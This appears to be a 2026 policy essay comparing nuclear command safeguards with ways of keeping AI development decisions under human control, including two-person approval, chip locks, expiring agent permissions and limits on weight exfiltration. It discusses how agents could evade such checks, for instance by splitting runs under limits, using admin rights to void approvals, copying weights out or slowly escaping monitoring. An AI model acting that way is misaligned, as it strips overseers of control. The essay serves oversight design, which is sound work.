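Almost no rule is both binding and specific about a decision in AI development. Article 14 is binding but covers other uses of AI, SB 53 is binding but lets companies choose who decides, and Anthropic's policy names the decision-makers but is voluntary. OpenAI's release committee comes closest to meeting both conditions.

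### What 25 researchers told interviewers

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* in August and September 2025, for 40 to 60 minutes each. Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, nine were academics, and the rest came from nonprofits and other firms. Twenty of the 25 counted automated AI research among the most severe and urgent AI risks.

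That share is weak evidence of what AI researchers in general think. The team invited 182 people, and only 14% took part. It found some of them by searching for papers on terms such as "intelligence explosion", and ten through personal contacts and recommendations. If half of those invited were worried about automated research, and were four times as likely to accept as the rest, 80% of the participants would be worried, which is exactly the share in the study. One researcher devised the categories, and Claude sorted the answers for the charts. According to the paper's abstract, 17 participants expected companies to keep their most capable research models increasingly to themselves, but the results section puts the number at ten of the 20 who clearly addressed the question. The interviews are therefore more useful for the reasons people gave than for the percentages.

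The interviewers asked about red lines, meaning limits that should trigger a strong response from companies or governments if a company crosses them. Participants disagreed about whether these would work. A former researcher at a leading company called them "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". A precise limit, such as a score on a particular test, is easy to enforce but may have little to do with the danger, while a limit such as "autonomous self-improvement" describes the danger but is vague enough that people would argue about whether anyone had crossed it. Participants also worried that a limit set too early would block useful research and one set too late would be useless.

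Reserving a decision for a person avoids part of this problem. For example, a rule that a person must approve any exemption from monitoring doesn't require anyone to measure how capable the model is or predict when it will become dangerous. The rule applies to a specific act that leaves a record. It is still hard to tell whether the person exercised any judgment, but a company can test that by planting flaws in the material they review.

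Almost all the participants favoured more transparency. The lead interviewer adds in *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (Field, 2026) that all the participants wanted governments to get better at forecasting AI's abilities and building safeguards. People who disagree on other questions can support transparency because it doesn't commit them to a forecast. But transparency alone would let a company hand every important decision to AI, as long as it disclosed that it had done so.

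### The sceptics

Only two participants clearly rejected the idea that AI could recursively improve itself. Many more doubted that the process would become explosive, and 16 transcripts contain some technical reason for doubt. Eleven discussed limited computing power and five discussed a shortage of data. Fifteen distinguished carrying out research from coming up with good ideas, and often expected coming up with ideas to be harder to automate. Two of them thought the real difficulty was telling good ideas from bad, which fits the later experiments in which agents did poorly on open questions.

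Academics were more sceptical than people at AI companies. Company researchers said that, from inside the companies, they had watched earlier objections fail. Sceptics replied that companies answer to investors and gain from exaggeration. One PhD student said that raising such ideas can make a researcher look like a crank, and a company researcher thought academics could lose funding for it. Because both groups work under pressure, a researcher's employer is a poor guide to who is right.

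One company researcher expected self-improvement to emerge much more gradually than in the picture where it doesn't exist until the day somebody gets it working. If the change is gradual, a rule that takes effect only when recursive self-improvement begins might never take effect, because no particular day would count as the beginning. The case for reserving decisions doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion, because a misaligned agent could do the damage that Pistillo and colleagues describe at today's pace of progress. Doubt about a sudden takeoff is a better argument against emergency measures designed for one than against requiring approval to weaken monitoring.

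### Approval for self-improvement

The boldest rule came from a meeting of Chinese and Western scientists in Beijing in March 2024, part of the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Field and colleagues quote the scientists' statement that no AI system "should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval". The original statement also requires human assistance, and it counts building a new AI system of similar or greater ability as self-improvement.

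The statement names a decision and reserves it for people, which few company policies do for research, but it leaves unclear how much a single approval covers. For example, Weco's engineers approved the AIDE² experiment, and an agent then proposed 99 rewrites without seeking further approval. The project complied with the statement if approving the experiment was enough, but broke it dozens of times if each rewrite needed approval. The looser reading would let a company approve "build the next model" once and leave everything else to agents, while the stricter one would bring back all the small decisions that automation is meant to remove. A workable rule would let one approval cover a run with fixed limits and require a new one before agents use more computing power, change the scoring or install the result.

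*Pacing the Frontier*, the July 2026 statement by AI company employees described earlier, is more cautious. It warns that the signatories' companies "could be close to automating AI research". Field counted 1,224 signatories in August, including Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist, and Pistillo and colleagues list 1,386. Anthropic and OpenAI have endorsed it. The signatories know the work better than almost anyone, so their alarm deserves attention. But they ask only for the means to slow down later. The statement doesn't commit their employers to slow down now or to keep any particular decision with a person.

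### Calls to slow down

The companies' own calls for a slowdown come with conditions. Bloomberg Law's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Anthropic suggested the world might benefit from slower AI development if its global peers agreed and somebody could enforce the agreement. In Mowshowitz's reading of the October filing, Anthropic will accept outside evaluators working inside the company but will slow down only as part of an industry-wide effort.

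In September, OpenAI's chief scientist expressed hope for a slowdown as the company described its progress toward recursive self-improvement. *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents were then doing three days of work for every day its human researchers worked. By November the figure was 5.7 days. If both figures measure the same thing, the agents' share of the work grew quickly while the company's leaders were asking for restraint.

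If every company waits for the others to slow down first, none will, so it matters a lot whether they can check on one another. Field recommends that the United States fund research on how to verify whether a large AI project has crossed an agreed limit, because a country can't credibly propose a treaty it has no way to enforce.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary on ai-today.org, says companies would have to show adequate safeguards at each successive threshold before going further. The first check would concern how well people can monitor the model. To help judge when a model reaches a threshold, OpenAI suggests perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts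 text. Perplexity follows directly from pretraining loss, which OpenAI's chief scientist had proposed using, so Kaplan's objection to loss applies here too, though OpenAI would also use other tests.

According to the same summary, OpenAI had already paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security, and said the pause hurt its competitive position. If so, a leading company can pause without waiting for the others, which weakens the claim that unilateral restraint is impossible. The proposal doesn't specify where the first threshold lies or what a company must do to pass the check. Until someone settles both, each company's leaders can decide whether they have reached the point where they promised to stop.

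## How nuclear command systems keep decisions with people

AI companies are still working out which decisions to reserve for people, and for which people. The United States settled both questions for the use of nuclear weapons decades ago. Only the president can order it, and neither military advisers nor Congress has to agree, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2020). It was harder to get one person's decision to hundreds of missiles within minutes while making sure nobody else could start a launch.

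### From satellite to launch key

If Russia fired missiles at the United States, infrared satellites would detect the heat of the engines within about a minute, and radars would pick up the missiles several minutes later. Satellites and radars work on different physical principles, so a fault in one is unlikely to show up in the other. Crews at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), which the United States and Canada run together, would then have to say how confident they were that the attack was real.

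If the warning looked serious, the president would join an emergency conference with the Secretary of Defense and others, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024). A military aide stays near the president with a briefcase of prepared options. To give an order, the president reads a code from a card to an officer at the Pentagon, who checks it and sends a coded message to the launch crews.

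The times below are rough estimates, several of them from Bruce Blair, a former launch officer who spent decades studying nuclear command.

| Step | Who decides | Time | What they know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Crews at satellite and radar stations judge whether their data are sound | About 1 minute for satellites, several for radars | Heat and tracks of the missiles |
| Assessment | NORAD's commander or a duty officer | About 3 minutes | Whether the sensors agree; whether there is a political crisis |
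| Conference | Commanders choose what to tell the president | A few minutes; the briefing on options may last 30 seconds | Size and likely targets of the attack |
| Order | The president alone | 10 minutes or less | The commanders' summary and advice |
| Authentication and transmission | A duty officer at the Pentagon | A few minutes | Whether the caller's code is the president's |
| Launch | Two officers in each underground control centre, or a submarine's crew | 1 or 2 minutes on land, about 15 at sea | Whether the codes in the message match those in their safe |

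A missile takes about 30 minutes to fly from Russia to the United States. If detection and assessment take five minutes, the conference five, and the steps after the order another five, the president has at most 15 minutes to decide. In practice the president has less, because the American missiles have to be well clear of their silos when the Russian warheads arrive. Ronald Reagan complained in his memoirs of having six minutes to respond to "a blip on a radar scope". A missile from a submarine near the coast could land in about 12 minutes, before the other steps were complete.

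Each person in the chain also knows less about the attack than the one before. The crew at a radar station sees its own data, the president hears a summary, and the launch officers read a message of about 150 characters. The officers can tell that the order is authentic but not whether it is justified.

### Always and never

In *Guarding the Guardians* (1992), the political scientist Peter Feaver called the central difficulty the always/never dilemma. Leaders want nuclear weapons that always work when the right person orders it and never work otherwise. Almost any measure that helps with one goal makes the other harder to meet. If using a weapon requires a code from Washington, a rogue officer can't use it, but neither can a loyal officer whose radio has failed.

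Permissive action links are locks that keep a nuclear weapon unusable until somebody enters the right code. They were an early attempt to ensure that weapons could never be used without authorization. By 1960 the United States had placed many nuclear weapons with allied forces in Europe, in some cases with a single American sentry between a foreign pilot and a bomb. President Kennedy ordered locks for those weapons in June 1962. Later versions disable the weapon after too many wrong attempts. With a six-digit code and ten attempts, a thief who guessed would have one chance in 100,000 of unlocking the weapon.

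Some officers disliked the locks because a lost code or a broken mechanism could disable a weapon in wartime. Blair claimed that the Air Force got around a similar control on its Minuteman missiles by setting the code to eight zeros until 1977, which the Air Force denies. American missile submarines had no equivalent until the 1990s, so for decades a crew could physically have launched without an outside code. Britain still relies on its submarine crews not to do so. A coded lock therefore protects the president's decision only if the people who run the weapons cooperate.

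The two-person rule requires two authorized people to act together before a sensitive step can happen. In a Minuteman control centre, both officers must turn their keys at the same moment, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both. Five centres share control of each squadron of 50 missiles, and two of them must send the command for an immediate launch.

A calculation shows why the designers chose two out of five. Suppose each centre has a 1% chance of failing to carry out a valid order, through breakdown or refusal, and a 0.1% chance of trying to launch without one. These figures are invented, and the calculation assumes the centres act independently.

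| Centres needed | Chance that a valid order fails | Chance of an unauthorized launch |
|---|---|---|
| One centre, acting alone | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Both of two | 1 in 50 | 1 in 1 million |
| Any two of five | 1 in 20 million | 1 in 100,000 |

Requiring two centres to agree, instead of relying on one, makes unauthorized launches far rarer but doubles the chance that a valid order fails. Letting any two of five centres launch makes both failures less likely than with a single centre. But if three crews refused an order they thought was insane, the other two could still launch the squadron's missiles. The two-of-five rule also gives no protection against an authentic order based on a false alarm, because all five centres would receive the same message and obey it.

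### The president's order and Major Hering's question

In 1973 Major Harold Hering, an Air Force officer training to launch Minuteman missiles, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force told him he didn't need to know, removed him from training and eventually discharged him.

Hering had found that nobody checks the president's decision to launch. The Pentagon officer confirms the president's identity, and advisers may object, but the Congressional Research Service notes that they must then transmit and carry out the order. General Mark Milley, then the country's most senior military officer, told Congress in 2021 that he was part of the chain of communication but not of the chain of command. Officers have a duty to refuse an illegal order, but lawyers review the prepared options in advance, so an officer would have little reason to think that an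 order to use one was illegal on its face.

In 2018, Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman proposed that before the United States used nuclear weapons first, the Secretary of Defense would have to certify that the order was valid and the Attorney General that it was legal. These officials are better placed to provide the missing check than a launch crew, which knows almost nothing about the situation. Certification would take time, but there is usually some to spare when no missiles are on the way. The argument for letting one person decide alone is much stronger when an attack is already under way.

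### Advance delegation and launch on warning

If only the president can order a nuclear strike, an enemy might try to prevent retaliation by killing the president first. In the late 1950s, Eisenhower addressed this risk by authorizing certain commanders to use nuclear weapons if they were under attack and couldn't reach him in time. Declassified records show that similar instructions stayed in force under Kennedy and Johnson. The public believed at the time that only the president could make this decision.

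Another answer is launch on warning, which means firing land-based missiles after sensors report an attack but before the warheads land. The United States keeps this option because its silos are at known locations and an attack could destroy them. However, a launch would depend entirely on the warning system being right, and no one can recall a missile in flight. American submarines at sea would survive an attack on the silos and could still retaliate, which weakens the case for launching on warning. A president who waited would risk losing the missiles in the silos, and perhaps being killed, but would find out whether the attack was real.

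### Perimeter

The Soviet Union built Perimeter, which Western writers often call the Dead Hand, to deal with the loss of its leaders. The system entered service in 1985. David Hoffman's *The Dead Hand* (2009) explains how it worked, drawing on the recollections of Valery Yarynich, an officer who worked on Soviet command systems.

Leaders first had to activate the system during a crisis. Its sensors then monitored Soviet territory for the light, shock and radiation of nuclear explosions, and the system checked whether its links to the General Staff were working. If it detected explosions and the links had failed, authority to launch passed to a few duty officers in a deep underground bunker. They would fire command rockets, which would fly across the country and radio launch orders to the remaining missiles.

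Soviet designers considered a version with no people in the bunker, but the leadership rejected it. Yarynich argued that the system they built made a mistaken launch less likely, because a leader who knew that retaliation was certain could wait when a warning was doubtful. That is a good argument about the leaders, but it is less reassuring about the officers in the bunker, who would have to make the last human decision with no superior to ask and hardly any evidence except what Perimeter gave them. They could have refused, but their situation would have pushed them towards launching. In 2011 the head of Russia's missile forces said that the system still existed and was on duty.

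### The false alarms of 1979 and 1980

The United States wants warning that is "unambiguous, reliable, accurate, timely, survivable, and enduring", in the words of the Congressional Research Service. On November 9, 1979, NORAD's screens showed 1,400 Soviet ballistic missiles heading for North America, according to records published by the National Security Archive. *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) reports that the display matched what operators expected of an all-out strike on command centres, bombers and land-based missiles. It also appeared at other command posts, so a local fault seemed unlikely.

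American bomber and missile forces went on full alert, and the emergency command plane took off, before anyone had confirmed whether the attack was real (Kimball, 2019). Meanwhile, officers contacted the satellite and radar stations directly and learned that the sensors had detected no launches. NORAD took eight minutes to conclude that there was no attack. The attack on the screens was a simulation, part of a drill that the system had treated as real (UPI, 2019).

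During the alarm of June 3, 1980, screens showed two incoming missiles, then none, then 200, according to The Black Vault, a website that publishes government records. A real attack wouldn't shrink and grow like that, and command posts were getting different numbers. Bomber crews had already begun to man their aircraft, but the sensors again showed no missiles.

The cause was a faulty computer chip. NORAD tested its communication lines by constantly sending messages in the same format as an attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The failing chip replaced some of the zeros with twos. Three days later, the computers produced almost the same false information. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) records that officers stopped this second false warning at a lower level, before it led to another threat assessment conference, but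 some bomber crews still started their engines.

One of these alarms nearly reached President Carter, the only person who could have ordered a launch. His national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, was about to phone him when he learned that the warning was false. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* dates this to November 1979, while Kimball places it in June 1980, when NORAD's computers were reporting 2,200 missiles. June seems more likely, since William Odom, Brzezinski's military assistant, described the Pentagon's conference call that night as "eerie".

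### Petrov's judgment in 1983

On September 26, 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the Soviet centre that monitored early-warning satellites. The computer reported a missile launch from the United States and rated the warning as highly reliable. It then reported four more launches.

Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He reasoned that an American first strike would involve far more than five missiles. He also distrusted the new satellite system, and his colleagues couldn't see the missiles on the satellite images. Ground radars later found nothing, but he had to report before they could confirm or rule out an attack. He said afterwards that he had thought the odds of a real attack were about even. Investigators found that the satellites had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as the flare of rocket engines.

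The evidence does not establish the popular claim that Petrov saved the world. He had no authority to launch anything, and his superiors would soon have had radar data. But relations between the two countries were at their worst in 20 years, and a confident report from him would have used up some of the few minutes the leadership had to decide. He was also an engineer who knew how the system could fail, and he thought a regular duty officer might have reported an attack.

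In each of these cases, people held back because they could compare the warning with something the faulty system hadn't produced. In 1979 and 1980 they had raw data from the sensors, while Petrov had mainly his own understanding of what a nuclear war would look like. It helped that officers who doubted a warning could say so without having to make the final decision.

### Whether safeguards cause accidents

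Scott Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* (1993) examines how American nuclear forces behaved in crises and peacetime, and finds many more near-accidents than the official record suggested. Sagan argues that a safeguard adds parts to a system, and that these parts can fail in ways nobody foresaw.

In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, saw a figure, probably a bear, climbing the fence and set off the sabotage alarm. The alarm also rang at other bases, but at Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring triggered the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer had to drive onto the runway to stop them.

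From 1961 the Air Force kept a bomber circling near its radar station at Thule, Greenland, so that the crew could report whether an attack had destroyed the station or its communications had failed. In January 1968 one of these bombers, with four hydrogen bombs aboard, crashed about seven miles from the station. The bombs' conventional explosives went off without causing a nuclear explosion. If the bomber had hit the station, commanders would have lost contact with the station and the bomber at the same time, as they would in an attack.

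The alarms of 1979 and 1980 also fit this pattern. A simulation caused the first, and messages meant to test the communication lines caused the second. Sagan also found that the organisations were slow to learn. During the 1962 crisis, a test tape at a New Jersey radar station made operators think a missile was heading for Florida from Cuba, and NORAD made a similar mistake 17 years later. Commanders who fear blame have reason to keep such incidents quiet, which makes it harder for others to learn from them.

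The same history also supports a more optimistic reading. In about 80 years, and with tens of thousands of weapons, no country has set off a nuclear weapon by accident or without authorization. People caught every false alarm, usually within minutes and well below the level of the president. After the 1979 false alarm the Air Force built a separate site for testing warning software, and after those in 1980 NORAD changed its test messages. Researchers who study aircraft carriers and air traffic control find that some organisations run dangerous technology very safely by training constantly, checking one another and keeping spare equipment, and nuclear forces may be among them.

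A clean record is weaker evidence than it looks, though. If the chance of an accidental nuclear explosion were 1% a year, there would be a 45% chance of having none in 80 years. At 95% confidence, the record rules out only a risk above about 4% a year, and even a much lower risk would be intolerable. Near-accidents are better evidence because there are many of them. Sagan's cases show safeguards failing together for reasons their designers hadn't considered, but they don't show that the safeguards did more harm than good. Without its backup sensors, NORAD would have had no quick way to dismiss the alarms.

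### What governments have promised about AI

Governments now use AI to sort intelligence and propose targets, and the United States is replacing much of its nuclear command network. The network may include about 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025). Many of these systems could use AI that has no role in launching weapons.

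In 2022 the United States, Britain and France jointly promised to keep people in control of nuclear decisions. The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) quotes the French and British wording, which covers "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions". In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi made a narrower agreement to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons".

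Suppose an AI system combined the satellite and radar data, rated an attack as 95% certain and drafted three responses, and the president picked one. That would satisfy the American and Chinese statement. The 2022 wording would also require people to be involved in producing the rating, because it informs the decision, but one officer watching a screen could count as involvement.

Congress has also addressed the issue, mostly in general terms. A 2023 bill, the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act, would have barred federal spending on any system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control, but it lapsed when that Congress ended. The defence law of December 2024 declares it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out the president's nuclear decisions. This protects the human role in the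 steps after the order, but does much less to protect it in the warnings and advice that lead to the order.

The General Assembly resolution, which Mexico proposed, goes further by demanding human control and oversight of entire nuclear command, control and communications systems, including any that use AI. It also urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies that put this into practice. The Assembly adopted it on December 1, 2025, by 118 votes to 9 with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations. But such resolutions aren't binding, and RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, points out that every nuclear-armed state opposed this one or abstained.

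| Commitment | What people must control | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US, British and French statement, 2022 | Actions critical to informing and carrying out nuclear decisions | A political promise with no inspection |
| US-China statement, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | A political promise with no inspection |
| US bill, 2023 | Any launch, through a ban on funding | Lapsed in January 2025 |
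| US defence law, December 2024 | The carrying out of the president's decisions | A statement of policy |
| UN resolution, December 2025 | The whole command system | Not binding; no nuclear-armed state voted for it |

The United States voted against the resolution even though it had already accepted human control in principle. Its delegation objected that a companion resolution on military AI might lead to "centralized control over a critical technology" (Arms Control Association, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). The United States therefore seems to object more to international rules on AI than to keeping people in charge. The companion resolution passed by 167 votes to 5 and led to three days of informal talks in Geneva in June 2026. In *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, Klare (2026) calls the talks the first such gathering under UN auspices.

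Talks in 2026 produced no agreement that binds the nuclear powers, and nearly all the support for strict rules comes from countries without nuclear weapons. The main conference on the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty failed to address AI and nuclear weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *Emerging Technologies and the NPT* (2026). On December 4, the 75 countries that have ratified the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control. All nine of those states had boycotted the meeting, according to 95.5 WSB's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026).

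### A person with minutes and a processed warning

These promises may not be enough to keep the decision with a person. If a president has only a few minutes and knows only an AI system's interpretation of the sensor data, the system may in effect have already made the decision, even though the president formally controls it. *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons* (Karim, 2026) quotes Braulio Fausto, a Mexican diplomat, who warns that the speed of AI could leave people less time to deliberate and calm a crisis. The UN resolution raises the same concern, along with automation bias.

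Fausto also acknowledges that AI might identify threats more accurately. If software cut the assessment from three minutes to one, the president could have two more minutes. But in 1979 officers used those minutes to call the radar stations. On June 3, 1980, the impossible sequence of numbers was a clue that an AI system might have removed by tidying up inconsistent data before anyone saw it. A faster assessment helps only if people can still make such checks.

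Better accuracy doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose the chance of a real attack in an ordinary year is 1 in 1,000. The warning system always detects a real attack, but it also produces a convincing false alarm once a decade. When the alarm sounds, the chance that it is real is about 1%. If AI cuts false alarms to one a century, that chance rises to about 9%, so the alarm is still probably false. But officers who had never seen the improved system give a false alarm would be more inclined to believe it.

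Now suppose the two countries are in a grave crisis and the chance of an attack that year is 1 in 10. With the improved system, the same alarm would be real about 91% of the time. The chance that an alarm is real depends heavily on how likely an attack was before it sounded. No sensor can measure that likelihood, and past data can't settle it, since no nuclear-armed state has ever launched such an attack on another. Petrov used this kind of judgment when he doubted that a war would begin with five missiles.

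The best defence of the present arrangement is that the president doesn't have to launch on warning. If submarines can retaliate after an attack, a president who distrusts the software can wait for evidence it didn't process, such as confirmation of a nuclear explosion. That gives the president more real control than a faster or more accurate system would. That control depends on advisers presenting delay as a serious option in a briefing that might last 30 seconds, and none of the commitments on AI requires them to.

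## AI and nuclear control points compared

A president who doubts a warning of attack can wait, because missiles won't launch without an order, but an AI company's agents keep running while the company waits. The table lists this difference with the others.

| | Nuclear launch | AI development |
|---|---|---|
| How often the decision comes up | No president has ordered a nuclear strike since 1945 | A few releases a year; thousands of experiments a day |
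| Time to decide | Minutes if missiles are on the way, otherwise longer | Weeks for a release; seconds for an agent's next action |
| What people control | Warheads, each in one place | Weights that anyone with access can copy, and agents already at work |
| Who has authority | The president, by law | Executives, mostly under rules their company wrote |
| What happens if nobody acts | The weapon stays inert | The agents continue |
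| How people recognize the decision | One order, with a code | A release is obvious; a gradual loss of oversight may not be |
| What the decider knows | A summary of sensor data | Test results and summaries, many written by AI |
| Whether anyone can undo it | Not after launch | Often, if someone notices in time |

### Files, authority and agents that keep going

An air force can discover that a warhead is missing by counting its stock, but a company whose model weights are copied still has the originals and may notice nothing. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that one compromised insider could steal the results of years of research in minutes. A lock inside a warhead stays with it if it is stolen, whereas a thief can run copied weights on any suitable computers, out of reach of the company's monitors.

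Companies can make weights harder to move. In a report on its security measures, Anthropic describes limits on how fast data can leave the systems that store the weights. If the weights take up one terabyte, a connection of 10 gigabits a second could send them out in about 13 minutes. With a limit of 10 megabits a second, the theft would take more than nine days, which gives security staff a fair chance of catching it.

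The law gives the president the power to order a nuclear launch, whereas an AI company can rewrite most of its own rules. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) pieced together the controls of a generic AI company from published policies, laws and other public documents. They found a named role that could expand a model's deployment before an audit, but none that could cut it back. They also couldn't find who had the authority to pause a model. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that companies may have assigned these powers privately, but then outsiders can't tell whether anyone failed to use them.

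Leaving the power to stop unassigned would matter little in a missile silo, because a missile doesn't launch if an officer is distracted, but AI agents keep working when an engineer is. According to Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab’s own code*, Anthropic and OpenAI review their internal coding agents' sessions only after the sessions end, when the agents have already made their changes.

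Code review does little to prevent the gradual loss of control that Moon and Boudreaux describe. Carlucci and colleagues point out that reviewers examine each change separately and not the combined effect. Suppose a company exempts 2% of its remaining monitored activity from monitoring each month. No single exemption looks drastic, but after three years 52% of the activity is unmonitored. Requiring an executive's approval might not prevent this, because she could have a sensible reason to approve each of the 36 changes. She should also have to approve the complete list of exemptions every few months, checking it against a limit set in advance.

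### Ten releases and 10,000 experiments

Suppose agents make 10,000 experiment decisions a day and a person spends two minutes reviewing each. That is about 333 hours of review a day, so the company would need 42 people working eight-hour days and doing nothing else. In two minutes, they could read little more than a summary. If a reviewer can study six proposals a day properly, as in the earlier example, the company would need about 1,667 reviewers, and twice that if every experiment required two reviewers.

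Ten release decisions a year would take 750 working days if five people spent three weeks on each. The two-minute reviews of experiments would take more than 10,000, yet each experiment would get only 1/18,000 of the time spent on a release. Three weeks also gives an executive time to send a proposal back and order another test. New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* points out that a president with "a handful of minutes" has little chance to ask for new options.

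*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Control requires a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, and enough capacity to handle obstacles. A company can add capacity by hiring more reviewers, but it falls behind again when it doubles the number of AI agents. Reducing the number of things people have to handle works better.

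The limit on agents' computing discussed earlier lets an executive approve a budget instead of each experiment. She could allow $5 million for a week's 70,000 experiments, with no more than $1,000 for any one of them, and software could refuse any experiment that would exceed either limit. The weekly limit matters because agents could split a large project into many experiments that each cost less than $1,000.

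People can't tell from a budget whether the experiments are any good, so they should also read a random sample. Checking 100 a day for 20 minutes each would take about four reviewers. Like random audits of what staff understand, this would soon reveal common faults, but a single disastrous decision would have only a 1% chance of being in that day's sample. Sampling is therefore safe only if the agents' permissions prevent any single step that could be disastrous.

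### Two people for weights and monitoring

Anthropic already applies a two-person rule to its model weights. It says an employee who needs access must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and that access expires automatically. A company could also require two-person approval before anyone publishes weights or weakens the monitoring of agents. Both decisions are rare enough for two people to examine each one properly.

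The two-person rule in a missile silo doesn't test whether an order is wise. If an AI company copied the rule directly, it would be protected against a rogue employee or a stolen account, but not against a bad idea that both people have orders to approve. To catch bad ideas, the company would need a second approver who doesn't report to the manager requesting the change and who decides before hearing the first approver's verdict.

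The computer system also has to refuse the change until both have signed. An agent with administrator rights over the approval system could make both signatures worthless. In *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*, Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella (2026) argues that the controls on a model's access and actions must be outside the model. He traces this to a 1970s security principle that no program should be able to bypass whatever enforces its permissions.

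People can also defeat the two-person rule. A chief executive might pressure both approvers, or staff might get used to an emergency exception. Anthropic's security report lists "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses" among its unfinished work. The standard it describes also did not cover sophisticated insiders, meaning people who have or can request access to systems that process the weights. Two such insiders acting together would satisfy the rule.

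An approver's absence is easier to deal with. A company could name five approvers and require approval from any two of them, just as a missile squadron needs launch commands from only two of its five control centres.

### Locks on large training runs

The closest AI equivalent of a permissive action link would be a lock on the chips. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes chips that could block a very large training run unless one or more authorities had signed an approval, perhaps after an audit of the developer.

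Petrie (2025) explains in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* how such a lock might work. Each chip would contain thousands of small circuits, each controlling some essential function. When the chip switches on, every circuit has an allowance of zero. Each circuit generates a random number and sends it to the authority, which signs a licence for that number alone, so nobody can reuse an old licence. The circuit checks the signature and raises its allowance. Every operation uses up some of the allowance, and the circuit stops working when it reaches zero. To get around the lock, a thief would have to disable most of the circuits without breaking the chip. Petrie estimates that 10,000 circuits would take up about 0.5% of an Nvidia H100.

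Who holds the signing keys determines whom the lock restrains. If the company holds them, the lock can stop a reckless engineer or an agent, but not the chief executive. A government holding the keys could stop the chief executive too, but it could also shut down a company for political reasons. Petrie suggests requiring several independent parties to sign together.

The always/never dilemma also applies to the licensing keys. Anyone who stole them could issue unlimited licences, and if every copy were lost, the chips would never work again. Backup copies make loss less likely but give thieves more targets. Staff may also defeat a lock they find inconvenient, as the Air Force allegedly did by setting its code to eight zeros.

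A developer could try to avoid the lock by splitting a large run into smaller ones. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a total computing budget for each chip, which would make this harder because small runs use up the budget too. The budget wouldn't help if better methods let a developer train a dangerous model with little computing. It also wouldn't restrain older chips, which are likely to remain in use for a long time, according to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026).

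*Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) argues that a "kill switch" that shuts a chip down completely would disrupt other work on the same system, and calls for controls that can slow the chip instead.

Companies could try the idea without waiting for new chips. The software that assigns jobs to chips could reject any run above a set size until the chief scientist signs for it. This is much weaker, since whoever controls that software can change the limit, but it would stop an agent without that access from starting a large run by itself.

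### Permissions that expire

A chip's owner can block a stop signal, so *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* treats an expiring licence as the only reliable remote off switch. Agents would then depend more on human action, as missiles do, because they would lose their powers unless somebody renewed them.

Companies already give people time-limited access. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends giving staff access to weights only for as long as they need it. An agent's permission to start training jobs could likewise expire after a week, and an exemption from monitoring could expire after a day. This requires a register of every permission, a person responsible for each, and a system that enforces the expiry dates and can't be edited by the agents.

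The danger is that renewal becomes automatic. If a company with 30,000 agents spent two minutes a week renewing each one's permissions, the work would take 1,000 hours a week, enough for 25 full-time staff, who would soon be approving everything. Grouping the agents into 50 types and spending an hour on each type would take 50 hours. An agent whose role changed would then have to change groups, or it would keep permissions meant for different work.

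Expiry can also cause damage if it cuts an agent off halfway through repairing a system. *The Open-Weight Paradox* describes a milder arrangement for chips, in which a missed check-in restricts what the chip can do but doesn't shut it down immediately. Similarly, after expiry an agent could be prevented from starting new work but still allowed to finish or undo its current step.

Some permissions should not expire without a safeguard. If a monitor's access to the agents' logs expired on a Sunday, the agents would be unsupervised until someone noticed, so the system should pause the agents whenever the monitor loses access.

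### Drills with false alarms

In a drill, staff might create a convincing alert that an agent is copying weights to an outside server. They would time how long colleagues took to notice it, find someone with authority to act, and pause the agent. In other exercises, the agent would have a legitimate reason for its behaviour, and colleagues should investigate and then let it resume. Nadella wants companies to test whole systems continuously, including failures and attacks as well as successful tasks, but doesn't describe false-alarm drills for staff.

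A drill could have shown OpenAI in advance how two and a half hours might pass between the start of a human review and the end of a run. If the gap that Carlucci and colleagues found in public documents also exists in practice, a drill would reveal it, because somebody would have to give the order to pause.

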